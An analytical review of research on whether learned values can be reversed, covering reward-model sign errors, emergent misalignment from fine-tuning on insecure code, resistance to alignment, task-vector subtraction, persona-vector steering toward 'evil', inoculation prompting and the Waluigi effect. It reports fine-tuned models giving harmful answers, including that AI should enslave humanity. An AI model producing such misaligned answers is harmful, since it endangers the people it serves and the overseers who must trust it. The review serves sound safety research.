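### Do learned values have a sign?

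Another reply was that a reversed AGI would seek what people most dread only if nearly everything else about it were right, including its description of their values. Otherwise it might just use people as building material. The commenter added that GPT-2's output was far from the worst possible, although Ziegler and colleagues call it "maximally bad".

Both descriptions are defensible. The text was about as bad as the labellers' instructions could describe, but far from the worst thing that could happen to anyone. The incident shows that a reward model trained on noisy ratings can be accurate enough for a reversed run to produce what its designers singled out as worst. It doesn't show that the same would happen with human values as a whole. Gao and colleagues found that hard optimisation of an imperfect reward eventually exploits its errors. Reversed optimisation should too, and might end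 up producing text that the reward model wrongly scores as terrible.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a system with an explicit V that it consults when choosing actions. One commenter accepted that a sign error could be dangerous in such a system, but seriously doubted that anyone would build AGI that way. The commenter added that specifying V correctly would then be the larger worry.

OpenAI's training program computed the reward as a single number and used it to update the weights. The finished language model writes text without that number. Its preference for cheerful or explicit continuations is spread over 774 million weights, and reversing the sign of every weight would almost certainly produce gibberish. The model would have a single sign to reverse only if training happened to create the kind of shared internal switch discussed under Nardo's post.

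## Experiments on reversing trained behaviour

An experiment supports the claim that training a behaviour makes its opposite easier to produce only if producing the opposite takes less optimisation after developers have trained in the desired behaviour than it does from the starting model. Researchers can measure the optimisation in training examples, trained parameters, size of the weight change or bits, as long as they use the same unit both times.

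In the earlier calculations, training made the opposite much less likely when the traits varied independently, but more likely when the opposite was a villain who imitated the target perfectly. Showing that a finished chatbot turns bad after a little more training therefore doesn't show that its earlier training made this easier, because the starting model might have turned bad even sooner. As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to measure how much training each model needs to reach the full opposite of the chatbot's character, but several measure part of this.

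### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including one that said AI should enslave humanity. They called this effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a later version of the work in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the journal version, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, and about 20% of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model.

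*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in controls trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. So neither fine-tuning nor faulty code alone was enough to cause it. It seems to matter that the examples showed an assistant giving people bad code without a good reason.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the experimenters selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. At 6%, a misaligned answer has a surprisal of 4.1 bits instead of 2.3. We can't calculate how many bits the fine-tuning saved, because the original model gave no misaligned answers.

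The experiment also started from a finished chat model. It shows that broad misbehaviour can take little optimisation to produce after post-training, but not whether it would have taken more before.

### Chat models and base models

Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments come closer to a before-and-after test. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and trained separate copies on secure code. They used 5,400 examples for each copy of an open model. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences three times each, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

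Schreiber and Goldstein count only the difference between the two copies as emergent misalignment, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one run.

The open models included a chat and a base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, so we can compare the effect of the same examples before and after post-training. The last row of this table is the reported number of training steps multiplied by the 128 examples in each step.

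| | Chat version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the first run | 3.06 points | 1.34 points (not significant) |
| Gap in the second run | 4.42 points | 2.29 points |
| Examples seen before the gap became significant | about 1,000 in both runs | about 4,600 in the second run |

The better-behaved version turned bad further and sooner, which appears to support the claim, but a larger fall doesn't imply a lower end point. If insecure code took every model to a score of 4, a chat model that started at 9 would fall by 5 points and a base model that started at 6 would fall by 2, although both would end up equally bad after the same training. The same problem affects the paper's broader result that models with higher initial alignment scores fell further (a correlation of −0.60). Schreiber and Goldstein add that this correlation may reflect how sensitive a model is to fine-tuning in general.

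The number of examples is also an imperfect comparison, because it marks when a gap became statistically detectable, and detection takes more examples when the scores are noisy. The base version's gap of 1.34 points was not significant, while a gap of 1.02 points in Qwen3-235B was, which suggests that the base version's scores varied more. A better test would use more than one pair of models and count how many examples each version needs to reach the same share of harmful completions.

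### Why narrow training has broad effects

A model can learn to write insecure code without developing the broad misbehaviour known as emergent misalignment. In the runs where misalignment emerged, the models had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task. In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The researchers couldn't inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but lowering its learning rate to 3% of the usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

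Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied why further training tends to spread the behaviour, using datasets of harmful medical, financial and sports advice. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* found that a generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss than one confined to the narrow task. Later papers also cite this work as suggesting that the general solution is more stable.

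A description-length argument makes this plausible. "Give bad advice" is a shorter instruction than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", and a network may similarly find it easier to change all its answers than to make the change depend on the topic. This is consistent with the results on early stopping, since a network can begin to learn the task before it settles on a general solution. However, training starts from the same chat model in both cases, so comparing the two solutions shows which kind of misbehaviour is easier to reach from that model, but not whether post-training made either of them easier to reach.

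Researchers have also found internal features that affect many bad behaviours at once. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, describe earlier work on a "toxic persona" feature, which is active when a model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature increases emergent misalignment, and weakening it has the opposite effect. The feature resembles the shared switch that a commenter on Nardo's post imagined. But it responds to characters in the pretraining text, so it may have existed before the model was trained to be a good assistant.

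### An opposite character or a damaged one?

If emergent misalignment replaced the assistant with its exact opposite, nearly every answer should be bad. Costa and Vicente scored four chat models from 0 to 100 for alignment, on the eight questions from the original study:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
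| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

These averages suggest a mixture of bad answers and unaffected ones. If bad answers scored 0 and the others scored as before, 27% of GPT-4o's answers and 55% of GPT-4.1's would have to be bad to produce the fall.

Costa and Vicente also had each model play 100 different characters and rate moral statements from 0 to 5. They measured how much fine-tuning changed the distribution of ratings as a KL divergence, with the expectation taken over the original models' ratings. The divergence was 2.03 bits after fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.57 bits after fine-tuning on secure code. Before fine-tuning, models from the four families differed from each other by 0.19 bits on average, counting each model's zero divergence from itself. These figures are for single ratings, pooled over all characters and questions, so they aren't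 comparable with the KL divergence of whole answers.

Much of the change was towards extreme ratings. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of cases before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question several times as the same character. A model that had only exchanged its own character for the opposite should still play other characters as well as before, so Costa and Vicente propose that insecure code also damages the model's ability to represent distinct characters. They found no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, which makes a general decline in ability a less likely explanation.

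Perhaps only a small part of the shift concerns alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Arnold and Lörch that attributed about 3% of the total change in behaviour to alignment. If so, counting all the bits by which the outputs changed would greatly overstate the shift towards bad behaviour.

### Returning to earlier behaviour

Further training could also make a chatbot worse by undoing its post-training. The model would then behave like the base model again, which may be unreliable without being the opposite of a good assistant. In the toy example, each trait would return to 50% rather than continue to 10%.

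Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency to return "elasticity". They define inverse alignment as using a small dataset to bring a trained model back close to the model it started from. Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses all its training data together. Let D₁ be the large pretraining dataset, D₂ the smaller alignment dataset and D₃ a still smaller set of new examples. The theorem states that adding to D₃ changes the compression of D₂ about k times as fast as that of D₁, where

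k = |D₁| / |D₂|

If pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment used ten million, k would be 100,000. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. A larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring, which stretches much less under the same force.

The printed definition has a sign problem. It subtracts the code length per token from a constant, so a higher value means better compression, but the text says lower values are better. The intended conclusion, that new data damages the compression of D₂ more, follows only if lower values are better. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which the paper describes as the theory's main limitation.

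A more serious problem is that the theory ignores the order of training. Suppose a model is pretrained on a million examples, half of them polite, and developers then add 1,000 polite examples. A model that fitted the combined data perfectly would be polite 50.05% of the time. Real fine-tuning on 1,000 examples can change behaviour far more, because they come last and the algorithm doesn't keep balancing them against the pretraining data. The theorem therefore may not explain why real post-training is fragile. It also isn't specific to reversing behaviour, since D₃ need not contain reversed behaviour.

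Ji and colleagues first tested whether it is easier to train a model back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning than forward to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each one at three stages. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Going back gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. In one comparison, the loss was 0.1589 going back and 0.2018 going forward, while in another it was 0.1719 going back and 0.1721 going forward.

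These losses depend on both how hard the model is to change and how predictable the answers are. If earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, going back would have a lower loss even if both directions required equally large changes. Subtracting the final loss on fresh answers, as excess description length does, would help to separate the two effects.

### More good examples, then bad ones

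The second experiment is closer to Nardo's claim because it uses examples of opposite behaviour and varies how much good training comes first. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They gave each model the first few words of a review and measured how often it continued positively. They repeated the experiment with safe and unsafe answers to questions.

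Models trained on more good examples performed better at first, but their performance dropped faster during the reversed training and ended up worse. The drop then slowed. In further tests, the initial drop was steeper for larger models and for models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast phase as a return to the pretraining distribution and the slow phase as resistance to leaving it.

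If the extra good examples made the model end up worse after the same number of bad ones, they reduced the training needed to produce the opposite behaviour in this setting. This is the most direct support for the claim among these experiments, although it concerns one trait and not a whole character. The smallest amount of good training was 1,000 examples, so these results don't show how much training it would take to produce the opposite behaviour directly from the base model.

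They also don't show that the positive sentiment of the first examples caused the effect. Training on 10,000 positive reviews teaches a model to write film reviews as well as to be positive, so the later negative reviews only have to change the sentiment. A control could start with 10,000 reviews of mixed sentiment. If negative reviews then changed the model just as quickly, the effect would come from learning about reviews in general. If starting with positive reviews still had a larger effect than starting with mixed ones, that would be much stronger evidence for the claim.

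Further training can also remove most of the visible bad behaviour a model has learned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. After 10,000 of these examples, only 0.1% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. It still gave misaligned answers at a low rate when prompts resembled the original coding data, which a test using only the standard questions would have missed.

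### Subtracting a behaviour from the weights

Instead of training on opposite examples, one can reverse the weight change that produced a behaviour. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained

The vector τ is the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights. Subtracting a multiple of τ from the pretrained weights moves the model in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The last column in this table shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

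| Version of GPT-2 | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained to raise its loss on toxic comments | 0% | over 10¹⁰ |

Subtraction removed toxic outputs more effectively than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, and it did little damage to the model's predictions. Raising the loss directly also removed toxic outputs but destroyed the model's ability to predict text.

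If we record only whether each output is toxic, fine-tuning on toxic comments shifts the distribution by 1.5 bits of KL divergence, while subtracting the vector shifts it by 0.04 bits. The starting model was already non-toxic 95% of the time, so it had little room to become less toxic. The fine-tuning and subtraction steps may also differ in size, because the experimenters chose how much of the vector to subtract.

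Subtraction produced less toxic text, but the experiment didn't test whether the text was unusually kind rather than merely non-toxic. Tests on image recognition also suggest that subtraction causes forgetting. For the largest model, subtracting task vectors lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a control task fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) likewise describes negation as a way to make a model perform poorly on one task while roughly preserving its accuracy on others.

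Subtracting the task vector from the fine-tuned model once gives the pretrained model, and subtracting it again gives the reversed model. In weight distance, the reversed model is therefore twice as far from the fine-tuned model as from the pretrained one, which is the opposite of what the claim would predict if it were about weight distance. But for someone who has both models, a short program can do the subtraction from either starting point, so the description is short in both cases.

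These distances needn't correspond to changes in behaviour. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a network's response to its weights is highly nonlinear, so simply adding and subtracting weights can have effects that a linear model doesn't predict.

### Steering a trait inside the model

Persona vectors apply the same idea to activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. The weights stay as they are. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains a method by Chen and colleagues that starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. The method collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, then subtracts one group's average from the other's. While the model writes, one can add a multiple of this difference v to its activations h:

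h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. If h has 4,096 numbers, as in Qwen3-235B, storing v at 16 bits per number takes about 66,000 bits. But anyone who has the model and the method can compute v from a short description of the trait, and choosing the sign of α takes one more bit.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows that steering towards "evil" can produce coherent text, with samples that scored above 90 out of 100 for evil and about 88 for coherence. These samples were selected to illustrate high scores on both, and the paper notes that fluency and coherence can vary under steering, so they don't show what a typical sample looks like. The paper also follows such vectors through pretraining, which suggests that a model can have a direction for evil characters without first being trained as a good chatbot.

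A negative α may not produce the trait's natural opposite. Researchers mentioned in the textbook extracted ten vectors, one for each end of five personality dimensions. Five vectors would have been enough if one end were always the exact negative of the other. To test Nardo's claim, one could measure the smallest α that makes a base model behave badly in, say, half of its answers, then measure it again after training the model to be good. The two values of α would need a common scale, because training can also change the size of the activations.

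### Making a trait unsurprising during training

The experiments described so far reverse a behaviour after training. Inoculation prompting instead tries to prevent a model from learning an unwanted behaviour by asking for it during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that prompt, but still often used capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

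The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising. If a model would normally answer in Spanish once in 1,000 times, a Spanish answer has a surprisal of about 10 bits. If the prompt raises the probability to 90%, the surprisal falls to about 0.15 bits. In the simplest case, the strength of the training update towards Spanish is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of a Spanish answer, and the prompt lowers 1 − p from 0.999 to 0.1. The prompt now supplies most of the information about Spanish, so training should write less of it into the weights.

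Several controls support this explanation. A prompt that resembled a working one but didn't mention the unwanted behaviour had no effect, and neither did an irrelevant string of characters. In another test, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt against Spanish. A similar test with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well, so an association isn't always enough.

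The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly lowered the rate of misaligned answers in three settings, including insecure code, while the models still learned the narrow task. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a drop from about 20% to about 3% for GPT-4.1-mini. This result helps explain the original control with educational code, because giving a harmless reason for writing insecure code also makes the examples less surprising.

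A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that how strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training predicts how training then changes it. In one test, a model was trained on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model later kept almost all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. If a prompt makes the model briefer than the training answers, training makes it less brief, and this change can carry over to ordinary prompts. The same answers can therefore increase or decrease a trait, depending on how strongly the training prompt already brings it out.

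However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts used against emergent misalignment often failed to produce it before training, perhaps because the chat models refused harmful requests. The explanation could still be correct. If a prompt raises a bad answer's probability from one in a million to one in 1,000, it removes about 10 bits of surprisal, but a small sample will probably contain no bad answers either way. Measuring the surprisal of the training answers with and without the prompt would test the explanation more directly than sampling.

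Inoculation also leaves some of the trait in the model, though it makes the trait harder to elicit with ordinary prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers very rarely under ordinary prompts and more readily under certain others. A prompt that only mentioned the security of the model's code was enough to elicit them. The researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the method works with reinforcement learning.

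### Tests and theories of the Waluigi effect

One recent result closely resembles the Waluigi effect. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a study in which a model trained on a film character's benevolent goals adopted the malevolent goals of the character's earlier version when the prompt contained a cue from the earlier film. Training the model to play the good version may have made the bad one easier to elicit, since the two share a name and a story. Confirming this would require giving the same cue to the model before it was trained on the benevolent goals. The result also depends on a particular pair of films that the model probably knew from pretraining, so it doesn't show that training a model to play a good character always makes the opposite character easier to elicit.

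Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a theorem instead of an experiment. They describe a model's output probabilities as a weighted product of the probabilities that several personas would give:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The weights β add up to 1. The theorem concerns what happens when the weight of a friendly persona, Luigi, rises while the model's outputs may change only slightly. If Luigi's extra weight alone would change the outputs by more than the limit, changes in other weights have to cancel part of that effect, for example by giving more weight to an opposed persona, Waluigi.

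Suppose the model combines Luigi, an exactly opposed Waluigi and a bland persona that gives every output the same probability. The bland persona has no effect on the outputs, so they depend only on Luigi's weight minus Waluigi's. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.2 and the limit allows that difference to grow by only 0.05, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.15. The bland persona's weight must then fall by at least 0.35.

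But with a rise of exactly 0.15, the outputs are the same as if Luigi had gained 0.05 and Waluigi nothing. They are friendlier than before, and Waluigi's larger weight has not made any bad output easier to get. Training could also stay within the limit by raising Luigi's weight less. As with Nardo's characters, whether a Waluigi has grown stronger can depend on how we divide up the same output probabilities.

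Lee and colleagues also state a simpler version, in which Waluigi is the only opposed persona and none of the others loses weight. These conditions contradict the conclusion that Waluigi's weight must rise. The weights add up to 1, so if Luigi gains weight and no friendly or neutral persona loses any, Waluigi must lose some. The general inequality avoids this contradiction, but the limit can also be satisfied without any change in Waluigi's weight if a second friendly persona loses the weight that Luigi gains.

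Lee and colleagues also prove that, for the same small KL budget, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. This is plausible if bringing out Waluigi gives training an extra direction in which to change the model. They describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline that assumes small changes and a finite set of outcomes, and they don't claim to have identified such personas inside a real model. Testing the prediction would require giving both strategies the same KL budget and comparing how often the resulting models misbehave.
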